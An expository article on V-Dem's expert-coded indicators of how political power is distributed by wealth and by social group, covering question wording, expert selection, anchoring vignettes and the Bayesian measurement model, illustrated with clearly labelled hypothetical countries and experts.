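# Expert-Coded Indicators of How Political Power Is Distributed by Wealth and Social Group

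## What the two indicators ask

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden publishes yearly data on countries' political institutions. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, identify seven ideals of democracy: electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative, egalitarian, majoritarian and consensual. V-Dem publishes an index for each of the first five and only partial measures of the last two. Version 16 of the data, released in March 2026, has 531 indicators, each recording one feature of a country's politics over time. It covers 182 countries from 1900 to 2025. For about 91 states and major colonies, a smaller set of indicators also covers the nineteenth century, often starting in 1789.

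Some indicators are facts that V-Dem's staff look up, such as the voting age or the number of seats the largest party won. Others are judgements about how things work in practice, made by country experts, mostly academics, who each choose a rating from a fixed list of answers. The file of individual expert ratings covers 273 indicators according to V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026), about half of the total.

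Two of the expert questions concern who holds political power. "Power distributed by socioeconomic position" (here, the wealth indicator) is about rich and poor, and "Power distributed by social group" (the social-group indicator) is about ethnicity, religion, region and the like. Each question has five possible answers, from 0 for the most unequal to 4 for equal, and a statistical model combines the experts' ratings into one score for each country and year. V-Dem (2026) uses both, with a matching question on gender, to build an index of equal access to power. The wording of the questions determines which shifts in power the experts can report, and so whether the scores can show power moving toward landowners, a religious minority or the owners of the most capable AI systems.

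### Why the questions call for judgement

Formal rights are easy to look up, but few people think they fully show how political power is distributed. In most countries today, the law gives every adult citizen one vote, whether rich or poor. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* contrasts universal suffrage with the long decline of working-class representation in the parliaments of France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Researchers can also count seats, but a member of parliament from a poor family may vote as the party's donors wish, and a rich one may vote for a wealth tax.

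It is even harder to measure who influences decisions. Suppose a parliament cuts the tax on large estates. The voting record would look the same whether rich donors pressed for the cut or most voters wanted it. If powerful people keep a subject off the agenda, there is no vote to examine. The sources of influence also differ between countries. They might be campaign money in one and land ownership or family ties to the army in another, so a count that works well in the first may miss most of what matters in the second.

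Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2025), in *V-Dem Codebook v15*, print the instructions that experts see, and these begin from the same problem: political power "cannot be directly observed", so the expert has to infer it from signs. A group has power to the extent that its members

- take an active part in politics, by voting for example;
- take part in civil society organisations, such as unions and campaign groups;
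- secure representation in government;
- can set the political agenda;
- influence political decisions;
- influence how officials then implement those decisions.

The last sign is easy to overlook, but a minimum wage does little for poor workers if employers can keep the inspectors away.

V-Dem asks experts to weigh all six and report "the overall picture" where the signs conflict, but it gives no weights. If poor citizens vote in large numbers and belong to strong unions but lose every fight over the budget, an expert who gives more weight to turnout will choose a higher rating than one who gives more weight to the budget, and both will have followed the instructions. Arguably the first two signs are weaker evidence than the others, since people sometimes organise because nobody in government listens to them.

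The instructions also exclude what V-Dem calls the "inevitable differentiation in power" between people who hold positions in the state and ordinary citizens. The two questions are about how power is divided among identifiable groups in the population. This is reasonable, since every large state has officials and every country would otherwise rate badly. But a president who closes parliament and rules by decree takes power from nearly everybody. Under this limit, if rich and poor lose alike and no region or religion gains on the others, an expert has no clear reason to lower either rating. V-Dem has other indicators for that kind of change, such as those on courts and legislatures as checks on the executive.

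A country's score on these two questions can't substitute for a democracy score, or the reverse. Houle (2018), in *Does economic inequality breed political inequality?*, treats democracy and political equality between economic classes as related but distinct. Power tends to be distributed more evenly in democracies than in autocracies, but Houle finds substantial variation within both.

### The wealth question

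V-Dem puts the question like this: "Is political power distributed according to socioeconomic position?" Each of the five answers describes wealthy people, people of average income and poorer people together. Set out by group, they look like this:

| Rating | Wealthy people | People of average income | Poorer people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A "virtual monopoly" on power | Almost no influence | Almost no influence |
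| 1 | A "dominant hold" on power | Little say | "Essentially no influence" |
| 2 | A "very strong hold" on power | Some influence, but only on issues that matter less to the wealthy | The same as people of average income |
| 3 | More power than others | Almost as much influence as the wealthy | A "significant degree" of power |
| 4 | No more power than others | A more or less equal share | A more or less equal share |

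This wording has been stable. WeSISpedia's *Power distributed by socioeconomic position*, an entry in the online guide to a research database, reproduces the answers from V-Dem's 2021 codebook, and they match the 2025 text word for word. Tufis and Hudson (2026), in *The Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook*, print both questions from V-Dem's 2026 data with a few small differences, such as "average wealth" where V-Dem had "average income". These are probably edits by International IDEA, which publishes their codebook. They also change a few words of the social-group question, which Our World in Data's *Equality of political power across social groups* reproduces from version 16 exactly as it stood in version 15. The change from income to wealth does point to an imprecision in V-Dem's own text, which uses wealth, income and "economic status" interchangeably. A retired farmer with a lot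 of land and a small pension could belong in two different columns of the table, depending on whether wealth or income is counted.

In a note to the experts, V-Dem acknowledges that every society has some economic inequality. It asks them to rate how far wealth and income translate into political power, rather than how much inequality there is. Two hypothetical countries illustrate the difference.

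In Halvia, a dozen families own the mines and most of the farmland, and the richest tenth of households take more than half of all income. But public money funds the parties, the law caps private donations at about a day's wage, and unions and tenants' leagues pick many of the candidates. Parliament has twice raised the tax on mining profits over the families' protests. An expert could defend giving Halvia a 3, and perhaps a 4.

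Wealth is much more equal in Torrin, but the distribution of power there fits answer 2 almost exactly. Most people own their homes, and the richest earn only a few times the average. However, candidates pay for their own campaigns, and only a couple of hundred merchants can afford to. The same merchants own both newspapers, and ministers show them trade bills before parliament sees them. Other citizens do get their way on school hours and village roads, which the merchants care little about.

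The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of income inequality that is zero when everyone has the same income and rises as income concentrates. It would show Torrin as much more equal than Halvia. The wealth indicator should rate Halvia as more equal because it measures how political power is distributed. Changes in the ratings over time should also reflect changes in political power. If Halvia's families double their fortunes and gain no influence, the experts should not change their ratings. If Torrin's merchants get no richer but buy the only television station and use it to choose the next government, the experts should lower their ratings.

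This distinction is easily lost when indicators are combined. Tufis and Hudson include both a Gini coefficient and the wealth indicator in a single measure of "economic equality", and a reader who sees only the combined figure might well find similar scores for Halvia and Torrin. Cole (2018), in *Poor and powerless*, measures income inequality and political power separately and examines how they are related. Using data for up to 136 countries between 1981 and 2011, Cole concludes that rich people have more political power where income inequality is high, and that the effect is often strongest in high-income and democratic countries. The results of any such study that relies on expert ratings depend heavily on whether the experts judged influence separately from income. An expert who sees villas next to slums and assumes that the people in the villas must run the government would help to produce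 the same correlation.

The answer options cause further problems, mostly because each one describes three groups at once. An expert might be rating a country where homeowners in steady jobs vote, organise and have nearly as much influence as the rich, while tenants on short contracts have almost none. The middle column of the table then points to 3 and the last column to 0 or 1. No answer fits both groups, so the expert has to decide which one counts for more.

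The steps are also uneven. Between 0 and 1, the rich lose a little power and people of average income gain a little, but the poor go from "almost no influence" to "essentially no influence", which if anything is worse. Between 2 and 3, the criterion changes from which issues ordinary people can affect to how much influence they have overall. A country where people of average income have a real say on taxes and wages, though clearly less than the rich, fits neither answer.

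V-Dem does not define who counts as wealthy, either. One expert may have the top fifth of households in mind and another the ten largest fortunes. V-Dem also does not specify whether experts should compare the groups' total power or their power per person. If the richest one percent of a population hold ten percent of the influence, their share is small as a group, but each has on average ten times the influence of the average person. V-Dem evidently knows about this problem, because it tells experts to compare power per person in its question on sexual orientation, but it gives no such instruction in the wealth question.

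Finally, the scale stops at equality, with no separate answer for countries where the rich have less power than others. Under answer 4, the rich have "no more political power" than others, which is also true if they have less, so a revolutionary government that takes the vote away from landowners could score a 4. Read literally, answer 4 could also fit a one-party state where officials decide everything and private wealth brings no political influence, since its economic classes are equal in having hardly any power. Experts may not read the answer that literally.

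### The social-group question

The second question has the same form: "Is political power distributed according to social groups?" Social groups here are those that people in the country distinguish by caste, ethnicity, language, race, region, religion or some mixture of these. V-Dem excludes groups defined by wealth or sexual orientation, which it covers in separate questions. It gives no fixed list of groups for each country. The relevant groups are those that residents see as different in ways that may matter politically. These groups can change over time, and one person can belong to several.

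Scores of 0, 1 and 2 all describe a monopoly on power that is "institutionalized", which V-Dem explains as "not subject to frequent change". At 0, a single group, a minority of the population, holds the monopoly. Apartheid South Africa, where a white minority ruled by law, fits this description. The white minority was also much richer than the rest of the population, so many of the same facts bear on the wealth question. At 1, several groups hold the monopoly but together still make up a minority. At 2, the several groups in charge together make up a majority.

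Answer 3 covers two situations. In one, every group has some power, but some have more than others. In the other, one group may control most of the power for a period, as long as "all significant groups have a turn". Answer 4 is for countries where all groups have roughly equal power, or where there are no strong differences between groups to begin with.

This scale therefore combines the number and size of the ruling groups, the permanence of their hold on power and whether power alternates. A real country may rank high on one of these and low on another. The scale also has no accurate answer for one ordinary case, in which a single group makes up 80 percent of the population and permanently shuts out the other 20 percent. Answers 0 and 1 describe ruling minorities, answer 2 describes a majority made up of several groups, and answer 3 is false because the minority has no power. Most experts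 would presumably choose 2 as the nearest.

A higher rating can also go with more exclusion. If one group with 40 percent of the population monopolises power, the rating is 0 and 60 percent of people are excluded. The rating rises to 1 if three groups that together make up 15 percent of the population hold the monopoly instead, even though 85 percent are then excluded. Neither rating depends on how harshly the rulers treat the people who are excluded.

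The top answer ends with the statement that group characteristics "are not relevant to politics", which fits a country with few internal divisions much better than one that keeps its language communities equal by reserving cabinet seats for each of them. In the second country, everyone has a fair share of power, but language matters to almost every appointment. An expert could give it a 4 because the communities are equal or a 3 because language is relevant to politics. As with wealth, the wording also doesn't specify whether a group of 5 percent and a group of 70 percent are equal when they have the same power or when each has power in proportion to its numbers.

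The requirement of permanence is the most awkward part for anyone studying recent change. Suppose army officers from one region seized the government last spring and filled the ministries with people from home. The score should be 0 if this is the start of a lasting monopoly, or 3 if it is one more turn in a long alternation. The expert has to choose now, though the answer depends on the next ten years. V-Dem lets experts change earlier ratings when they find better information, so a wrong guess can be corrected. But the fall in the score may then appear only in a later release of the data, as a revision to a year that looked normal when the experts first rated it.

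## How country experts are chosen and how they rate

In most countries, about five people make judgements like that one. V-Dem sorts its expert questions into about fifteen surveys by theme, such as elections, the judiciary and the media, and most experts answer only the surveys in their own field. The wealth and social-group questions are both in the survey on political equality. Dr Pask, an invented expert, will serve as an example of how someone comes to answer them. Pask is a sociologist who studies trade unions at a university in Torrin, the hypothetical country where a couple of hundred merchants dominate politics.

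### From nomination to invitation

When V-Dem began recruiting in 2012, its regional managers, mostly professors working in the region, drew up lists of 100 to 200 names per country with help from local scholars. According to Coppedge and colleagues' 2026 methodology, names can now also come from experts who already rate the country or from V-Dem's wider academic network. Between 2019 and 2025, experts could also answer an open call on social media. V-Dem has considered over 30,000 people and recruited more than 5,000 of them.

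The project team compiles Pask's biography, publications, degree, employer, country of origin and country of residence, and then applies five criteria:

- knowledge of the survey's subject, which candidates usually show through an advanced degree, publications or a post such as senior judge;
- connection to the country, since at least three of the five experts on each survey should be nationals or permanent residents;
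- seriousness, which V-Dem judges partly from the reasons that applicants give for wanting to take part;
- impartiality, which rules out anyone with close ties, past or present, to a political party, senior government officials or a politically affiliated think tank;
- variety of professional background within the group, so that the experts don't all come from one institution.

Pask's research on unions does not rule out serving as an expert, but having advised Torrin's labour party would. The rule on nationals and residents is meant to limit Western and Northern bias. V-Dem relaxes it where few qualified people in the country are independent of the government, or where taking part could put them in danger. Many of those countries are presumably autocracies, so experts living abroad may be rating the countries where power is hardest to observe.

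None of the five criteria concerns an expert's own wealth or social group, which is a little odd given that the two questions are about how power is distributed by wealth and social group. Five well-qualified nationals could all belong to the same language community and live in the same well-off suburb. About 30 percent of V-Dem's experts are women, which V-Dem regrets. About 85 percent are academics, roughly 70 percent work at a university and three quarters have a doctorate. Academics probably know the research on Torrin's parties very well, but few will have run a campaign or lobbied a ministry.

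V-Dem aims for five experts per question partly because of a trial run in 2011. *Organization and Management* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues 2026) describes the trial. V-Dem chose two countries in each of six regions, one it expected to be easy to rate and one it expected to be hard, such as Mexico and Suriname. Almost 100 experts submitted 461,000 ratings, and V-Dem concluded that it needed more people per question. It now usually recruits seven or more for each survey because some never start or finish. The average for version 16 was 5.1 per country and survey. In some small and little-studied countries, V-Dem can't always find five, and it sometimes asks individual experts there to answer all the surveys.

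If Pask accepts, V-Dem pays her a small sum for each survey she completes. Coppedge and colleagues doubt that money attracts many people, since experts could earn far more elsewhere and V-Dem has had trouble recruiting in the richest countries as well as the poorest. V-Dem also keeps her name secret, storing experts' identities separately from their ratings and refusing to confirm or deny that a particular person takes part. In a repressive country, exposure could endanger Pask or her family, and a country that is safe now may become repressive later. Governments also have a reason to pressure experts, because international organisations use the data to assess countries. Because of this secrecy, outsiders can download every rating but can't check the credentials of the person who gave it.

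### At the rating screen

Pask logs in with a random username and can take the survey in English, French, Spanish or Russian. About 81 percent of experts use the English version, although most are not native speakers. To answer the wealth question, they must distinguish between phrases as close in meaning as a "dominant hold" on power and a "very strong hold".

As a recent recruit, Pask rates every year from 2005 onwards. Suppose she thinks Torrin was a 2 until the merchants bought the television station in 2019, and has been a 1 since. She doesn't have to enter each year separately, because an expert can click on a rating and drag it across many years, as Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) describe in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*. The platform does not record when experts use this feature, so Pask's fourteen identical ratings for 2005 to 2018 could be fourteen judgements or one.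 Pemstein and colleagues consider it obvious that experts judge whole periods at once, and their statistical model allows for this. If Pask knows exactly when something changed, she can enter the day.

She gives her confidence in each rating as a figure from 1 to 100, guided by short descriptions at points such as 20, 40 and 60. She might put 90 for last year and 60 for 2005, when she was still at school. V-Dem uses these figures when it combines the ratings. She can also write in a comment box at the end of each section, where she could explain that one answer fits Torrin's tenants and another fits its homeowners.

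Pask works alone, without seeing the other experts' ratings or discussing her own with V-Dem's staff, though she can ask the staff how the process works. If V-Dem had instead asked the five experts to meet and agree on an answer, the most senior might have decided it, and the data would not have shown how far the others disagreed. Coppedge and colleagues want to preserve that disagreement because they use it to estimate how uncertain a score is. But experts who work alone can't correct one another. If only one of the five knows that the merchants' lawyer drafted last year's tariff law, the other four will rate without that information.

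### Connecting experts on different countries

Most experts rate only one country, which makes countries hard to compare. In a 2018 policy brief, V-Dem gives the example of two experts who see the same level of freedom in a country, but one calls it "somewhat" respected and the other "weakly" respected. If two experts on Torrin consistently differ in this way, the difference is visible because they rate the same years. But if everyone who rates Torrin is strict and everyone who rates Halvia is lenient, the ratings alone can't show whether the countries differ or only the experts' standards do.

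V-Dem has three ways to find out. One is to ask some experts to rate a second country over the same period as their own. If Pask also rates Halvia from 2005 onwards and gives lower ratings than Halvia's own experts for the same years, she is probably stricter than they are. The comparison also helps V-Dem estimate how strict her colleagues in Torrin are. Between 600 and 700 experts have rated a second country, about 12 percent of the total. At first, V-Dem encouraged them to choose a country with a very different history from their own, so that they would use more of the scale. It now steers them towards countries that few outsiders have rated. V-Dem can't extend this method very far, because many experts don't feel qualified to judge another country, and Pemstein and colleagues think they are often right.

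About 350 experts have rated several countries for a single date, usually 1 January 2012, covering 5.5 countries on average and as many as 14. Their ratings link many countries with little effort, but some of these experts saw a country quite differently from its specialists, which could make its score jump for that one year. Since version 10, V-Dem has used these ratings only to learn about the experts' standards and no longer counts them directly towards the countries' scores.

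The third device, the anchoring vignette, requires no knowledge of any real country. It is a short description of an imaginary case, with no country name or date, that contains everything an expert needs to choose an answer. The following example for the wealth question is invented and does not come from V-Dem's surveys:

> Nearly all members of parliament come from rich families or depend on them for campaign money. Laws on tax, land and wages have followed the wishes of the wealthy for decades. People of average income vote in large numbers, and their associations have won some changes to schools and bus services. Poorer people have few organisations, but parliament restored a food subsidy last year after they marched on the capital.

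Pask gives this country a 2 because ordinary people have some influence there, but only on matters that the wealthy care less about. Dr Ruun, another fictional expert, who covers a country called Ostrel, gives the same country a 1 because a few bus routes and one subsidy amount to "little say". Both answers are reasonable. V-Dem writes vignettes that fall near the border between two answers because that is where experts with different standards disagree.

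Now suppose that Pask has given Torrin a 2 and Ruun has given Ostrel a 1. The two countries may well be about equal, even though a higher score means that power is more equally distributed, because each expert rated their own country the same as the same imaginary one. In that case, the scores differ because the experts have different thresholds for switching from a 1 to a 2. One vignette is not enough to establish this, because each rating covers a range of cases and Ruun may have read carelessly. V-Dem therefore uses vignettes from along the whole scale and looks for patterns over many answers.

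In practice, experts often rate the same description differently. Vieira (2024), in *A Pilot Study using Anchoring Vignettes and the Rasch Probabilistic Model*, analysed the answers of 142 V-Dem experts to vignettes on political deliberation. One vignette described a country with very little public debate over policy, which V-Dem intended to fall between 0 and 1 on a scale that runs to 5. Of the experts, 72 chose 0 or 1, 49 chose 2, and 21 chose a higher score. Many more experts, 123, chose one of the two intended answers for a vignette about how widely leaders consult before a decision.

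Vieira suspects that the wording of the answers caused the trouble, since answers 1 and 2 on public debate both describe countries where debate is allowed but ordinary people have little part in it. This is a guess, because Vieira did not have the text of the vignettes, and an unclear vignette could have had the same effect. If the guess is right, the wealth question may have a similar problem, since the rich are firmly in charge in both answers 1 and 2. Differences in standards can't explain everything in these figures, because five experts gave the highest possible rating to the country with almost no public debate, which looks more like a mistake than leniency.

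V-Dem introduced 116 vignettes for 31 questions in its 2015–16 update and now has them for nearly all its expert questions. It rewrites vignettes that experts rate inconsistently. Rating them is voluntary for experts on the period since 1900, although often close to 80 percent of returning experts have done it. Those who agree get vignettes for a random selection of the questions they have answered, typically a fifth. So in any one year, most people who answer the wealth question won't see a vignette for it. Vignettes also can't show who knows the most about a real country, since everyone gets the same facts.

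### Rating the distant past

For the years before 1900, most countries have only one expert. A few have two, either because the country is especially important or because V-Dem had doubts about the first set of ratings. Each expert answers all the historical questions, including those on courts and parties as well as wealth and social groups. V-Dem looked for historians with a broad knowledge of the country's politics, ideally people who had written a well-known book on the subject, and dropped the requirement for nationals or residents. It gave them more time and pay than other experts and expected them to work through the sources. They may also choose to be named publicly, since ratings of such early periods are less likely to put anyone at risk.

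Because there are so few historians, V-Dem relies more heavily on the devices that connect experts' ratings. Every historian must rate several hundred vignettes, and about a third have also rated three other countries for a single year. Nearly all of them rate twenty extra years, typically 1900 to 1920, which the modern experts have rated too. Pemstein and colleagues found that, for these shared years, many historians rate the same country higher than the modern experts do. They think historians apply a lower standard because most countries were less democratic before 1900. For example, a historian who has spent years studying a parliament elected by a few thousand landowners might well find 1910 fairly equal.

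V-Dem can use overlapping ratings to correct for a historian's generous standard, but these can't show whether the historian rated 1850 correctly. If the historian overlooked a banking family's influence in that decade, there is usually no second rating to suggest the mistake.

Modern experts can have the opposite problem. Someone who thinks only about the last twenty years may give the lowest ratings to cases that look mild beside those of 1900. Since version 10, V-Dem has therefore asked new recruits to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well. Pask may know little about Torrin in 1900, but V-Dem uses these answers only to anchor her sense of the scale. This seems to work. Pemstein and colleagues report that recruits who rate these years agree more closely with experts who rated the whole period than earlier recruits did.

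### The limits of public evidence

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert's work as gathering information that is hard to find, deciding what matters most and summarising it. Pask can read the donation records, count the merchants' relatives in the cabinet and compare new laws with what the merchants asked for, but she can't know what a minister promised them over dinner. States also hide some evidence on purpose. Pemstein and colleagues note that many conceal how far they rely on killing political opponents.

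V-Dem's impartiality rule widens this gap. The minister's closest adviser may know exactly who asked for the tariff law, but the rule bars that adviser from serving as an expert. This is probably the right choice, because the adviser would also have good reasons to lie, but it leaves the ratings to people who mostly learn about decisions from the outside.

Having five experts is little help here because the merchants own both of Torrin's newspapers. If all five experts rely on those newspapers, they will miss the same facts. They may still agree closely and report high confidence, which would make the score look more certain than it should. Using several experts helps more with individual mistakes. People who work separately are unlikely to share a personal grudge or misread a question in the same way, so some of these mistakes cancel out. Historians have an advantage because they can often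 read the letters and minutes that ministers once kept private, but for a deal made this year, such documents may not come out for decades.

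## How separate ratings become one score

Suppose Pask and two of her colleagues give Torrin a 2 on the wealth question for 2015, and the other two experts give it a 1. The plain average is 1.6. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, note that most expert surveys in political science publish averages like this one. Averaging makes no adjustment for experts who are less careful or who use the five answer options differently. If the two experts chose a 1 only because they are stricter, 1.6 is too low.

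V-Dem instead uses a statistical model that estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is. The model comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams. An examiner can't observe a pupil's ability directly, so infers it from the answers to questions of varying difficulty. In V-Dem's model, the country is like the pupil, and each expert is something like an exam question. A strict expert is like a hard question, because a country needs a more equal distribution of power to get the same rating from that expert.

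### From perception to rating

The model describes a rating in two steps. First, the expert forms an impression of how equally power is distributed. For expert $r$, rating country $c$ in period $t$, this is

$$\tilde{y}_{ctr} = z_{ct} + e_{ctr}$$

Here $z_{ct}$ is the country's true position on the latent scale, $\tilde{y}_{ctr}$ is the position the expert perceives, and $e_{ctr}$ is the expert's error. The model assumes that the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, which means that each expert is right on average and $\sigma_r$ is the size of that expert's typical mistake.

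The expert then has to turn this impression into one of the five answers. Each expert has four thresholds, $\tau_{r,1}$ to $\tau_{r,4}$, and $\tau_{r,k}$ is the point at which the expert switches from a rating of $k-1$ to a rating of $k$. Strict experts have higher thresholds than lenient ones. Together, the two steps give the probability of each rating:

$$\Pr(y_{ctr} = k) = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k+1} - z_{ct}}{\sigma_r}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k} - z_{ct}}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

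In this formula, $y_{ctr}$ is the rating the expert enters, $k$ is a whole number from 0 to 4, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The lowest rating has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit, so $\tau_{r,0}$ is minus infinity and $\tau_{r,5}$ plus infinity. Statisticians call this an ordinal probit model.

V-Dem's code uses an equivalent version with $\beta_r = 1/\sigma_r$ and $\gamma_{r,k} = \tau_{r,k}/\sigma_r$, which turns the first term into $\Phi(\gamma_{r,k+1} - \beta_r z_{ct})$ and the second into $\Phi(\gamma_{r,k} - \beta_r z_{ct})$. Here $\beta_r$ measures the expert's reliability. If it is close to zero, the country's true position has little effect on the expert's ratings, which are then mostly noise.

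### The assumptions the model starts from

Each of the five experts has four thresholds and one reliability figure, which makes 25 unknown numbers in addition to Torrin's scores. The ratings alone can't determine them all, especially as most experts rate only one country. V-Dem therefore uses a Bayesian model, which starts with assumptions about each unknown number and revises them to fit the ratings.

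The assumptions about thresholds come in layers. Each expert's thresholds lie near the average for experts on the same country, and each country's average lies near a world average:

$$\gamma_{r,k} \sim N(\gamma^{c}_{k},\, 0.2), \qquad \gamma^{c}_{k} \sim N(\gamma^{\mu}_{k},\, 0.2), \qquad \gamma^{\mu}_{k} \sim N(0,\, 6)$$

The middle layer helps V-Dem estimate the thresholds of experts who have rated only Torrin. If one of Torrin's experts also rates Halvia and turns out to be strict, the model raises its threshold estimates for that expert and, slightly, for Torrin's other experts.

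The figure of 0.2 limits how much experts are likely to differ, and Pemstein and colleagues admit that it is somewhat arbitrary. Their text calls it a variance, but their code treats it as a standard deviation. If it is a standard deviation, the model assumes at the start that about 95 percent of experts have thresholds within 0.55 of the world average. If it is a variance, the range is 1.24 either way. Neighbouring thresholds are often about 1 apart, so the smaller range lets experts differ from the average by about half an answer category, and the larger by more than a whole one. The smaller range is probably right, because Marquardt and Pemstein describe a similar figure in an earlier version of the model as a standard deviation. Experts can still differ by more than this, but the model will estimate a very large gap only if there is plenty of evidence for it.

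The model assumes that each expert's reliability is around 1 and rules out values below zero. V-Dem therefore assumes that no expert reads the scale backwards.

The model also needs a starting estimate for each country's position. The usual choice is zero, the middle of the scale, but this worked badly for countries whose experts gave the same high rating year after year and had rated few other countries. Pemstein and colleagues show that, with zero as the starting estimate, the Netherlands' score on V-Dem's question about political killings fell in 2013–14, even though this was the only period in which all the experts agreed there were none.

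V-Dem now starts from the experts' average rating, weighted by the confidence they report. It subtracts the average across all countries and periods and divides by the standard deviation:

$$m_{ct} = \frac{\hat{y}_{ct} - \bar{y}}{s}, \qquad z_{ct} \sim N(m_{ct},\, 1)$$

Torrin's average for 2015 is 1.6 if all five experts are equally confident. If the average across all cases is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.8, Torrin's starting estimate is $(1.6 - 2.0)/0.8 = -0.5$. The experts' confidence figures are used only to calculate starting estimates. Pask's low confidence in her 2005 rating reduces its influence on the starting estimate, but the model otherwise gives that rating the same weight as her rating for last year.

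V-Dem adjusts its starting estimates to account for historians, who often rate more generously than modern experts. Suppose Torrin's historian gave the years 1900 to 1920 an average of 2.4, and the modern experts gave them 1.9. V-Dem then subtracts 0.5 from the historian's nineteenth-century ratings when it computes the starting estimates. The model itself still uses the original ratings. V-Dem makes a similar adjustment for modern experts who joined after the first wave but before version 10.

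V-Dem enters vignettes into the model as if they were additional countries. Each vignette is meant to fall between two of the possible answers, and V-Dem sets its starting estimate based on which two, using evenly spaced values between −1.5 and 1.5.

### Merging years

Nobody on the Torrin panel changes a rating between 2005 and 2018, but Pask may have made one judgement and applied it to all fourteen years. If the model counted those years as fourteen separate agreements, it would estimate the experts to be extremely reliable and give the scores very narrow uncertainty intervals. V-Dem therefore treats any period in which no expert on the country changes a rating as a single observation. When Pask lowers her rating in 2019, a new observation begins for all five experts, including those who did not change theirs.

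Pemstein and colleagues think this is probably too cautious, since some experts may have judged each decade separately, but they prefer intervals that are too wide to ones that are too narrow. Coppedge and colleagues report that merging also makes countries easier to compare, because it gives more weight to experts who have rated a second country.

A drawback of merging is that if the unchanged stretch began in 1990, the model applies Pask's rating to all of it, although she rated only the years from 2005. V-Dem is then relying on her longer-serving colleagues to have noticed any change in the 1990s.

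V-Dem also tried linking each year's score to the previous year's, since institutions usually change slowly, but this smoothed out abrupt changes. For example, every expert gave Germany the lowest rating on political killings for the years of the Holocaust, but the high ratings for the post-war period pulled up the scores for the Holocaust years. V-Dem dropped the idea, so a score can fall sharply from one year to the next if the ratings do, which helps anyone looking for sudden shifts of power.

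### The score as a weighted average

If the experts' perceptions were known, the rest would be simple. The starting estimate $m_{ct}$ has a variance of 1, and each perception has a variance of $\sigma_r^2 = 1/\beta_r^2$. Multiplying the normal distributions together gives a probability for each possible value of $z_{ct}$, and its logarithm is, apart from a constant,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(z_{ct} - m_{ct})^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_r \beta_r^2(\tilde{y}_{ctr} - z_{ct})^2$$

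This is highest where its derivative is zero, at

$$\hat{z}_{ct} = \frac{m_{ct} + \sum_r \beta_r^2\, \tilde{y}_{ctr}}{1 + \sum_r \beta_r^2}$$

and the variance around that value is $1/(1 + \sum_r \beta_r^2)$. The best estimate is thus a weighted average of the starting estimate, with a weight of 1, and the experts' perceptions, each with a weight of $\beta_r^2$.

Equations 7 and 8 in Pemstein and colleagues' paper have $\beta_r$ where this derivation has $\beta_r^2$. An expert whose errors are half as large as a colleague's should count four times as much, but the printed equations count that expert only twice as much. The difference looks like a slip between the two versions of the model. If $\tilde{y}_{ctr}$ were measured in units of the expert's own typical error, $\beta_r$ would be correct in the numerator, but the denominator would still need $\beta_r^2$. The published scores should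 not be affected, because V-Dem's code works directly from the probit formula and doesn't use these equations.

The starting estimate has the same weight as one expert with a reliability of 1. With five such experts, it makes up a sixth of the total weight. Where a single historian covers the nineteenth century, the estimate makes up half and comes from that historian's own ratings.

### Torrin's five ratings

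Suppose the world-average thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. V-Dem would also aim its vignettes at these positions for a question with five answers. Pask and her two colleagues use the world-average thresholds. The two strict experts have thresholds that are 0.5 higher, which V-Dem has learned from their vignette ratings. All five experts have a reliability of 1.

When Pask gives Torrin a 2, she most likely perceives it somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5. A strict expert who gives it a 1 probably perceives it between −1 and 0. These ranges overlap, so all five experts could be seeing exactly the same thing. Taking the middle of each range as the perception gives three values of 0 and two of −0.5, and the formula then gives

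$$\hat{z} = \frac{-0.5 + 3 \times 0 + 2 \times (-0.5)}{1 + 5} = -0.25$$

The real perceptions are unknown, so V-Dem's software averages over all the possible ones. In this case, that makes almost no difference to the result.

To put −0.25 back on the scale from 0 to 4, V-Dem calculates the probability that a typical expert would give Torrin each rating. It uses the probit formula again, with the world-average thresholds and a reliability of 1.

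| Rating | Typical expert's range on the latent scale | Probability | Rating × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below −1.5 | 10.6% | 0.00 |
| 1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 29.6% | 0.30 |
| 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 37.2% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 18.7% | 0.56 |
| 4 | Above 1.5 | 4.0% | 0.16 |

The last column adds up to 1.76, while the plain average is 1.6. Without the adjustment for different standards, the model would have placed the two strict experts' perceptions at −1 instead of −0.5. The latent estimate would then have been −0.42, which converts to 1.60, the same as the plain average.

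The correction is incomplete because the starting estimate of −0.5 still includes the strict experts' unadjusted ratings. Less reliable experts also count for less. If the strict experts also made errors twice as large as their colleagues', each would count a quarter as much, and the latent estimate would rise to −0.17.

All of this depends on having vignettes or ratings of other countries as evidence that the two experts are strict, rather than that the other three are lenient. Without that evidence, the model would have to rely on its assumption that thresholds lie near the average.

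### The published versions

The model has to estimate the thresholds, the reliabilities and the countries' positions all at once, and no formula gives the answer directly. V-Dem therefore uses a computer simulation that draws 1,800 plausible sets of values, which can take from a couple of hours to several days per question. The score for a country and year is the median of its draws, and the uncertainty interval is the narrowest range that contains 68 percent of them.

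V-Dem publishes each score in three versions:

- the latent estimate, which has no suffix (v2pepwrses for the wealth indicator), usually lies between −5 and 5 and is close to zero for an average case;
- the "original scale" version, with the suffix _osp, is the 0 to 4 figure from the table above;
- the "ordinal scale" version, with the suffix _ord, is the single whole number that fits best.

For Torrin, these would be −0.25, 1.76 and 2. If V-Dem knew every threshold and reliability exactly, the uncertainty interval on the 0 to 4 version would run from about 1.4 to 2.2, but the real interval would be wider.

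The second and third versions measure different things. There is roughly a 70 percent chance that Torrin's true position lies in the range for a 2, but only a 37 percent chance that a typical expert would give it a 2, because individual experts misperceive countries. The 0 to 4 version includes this error, so its scores rarely come very close to either end of the scale. In the example, a country exactly on the threshold between 3 and 4 would get 3.3 rather than 3.5.

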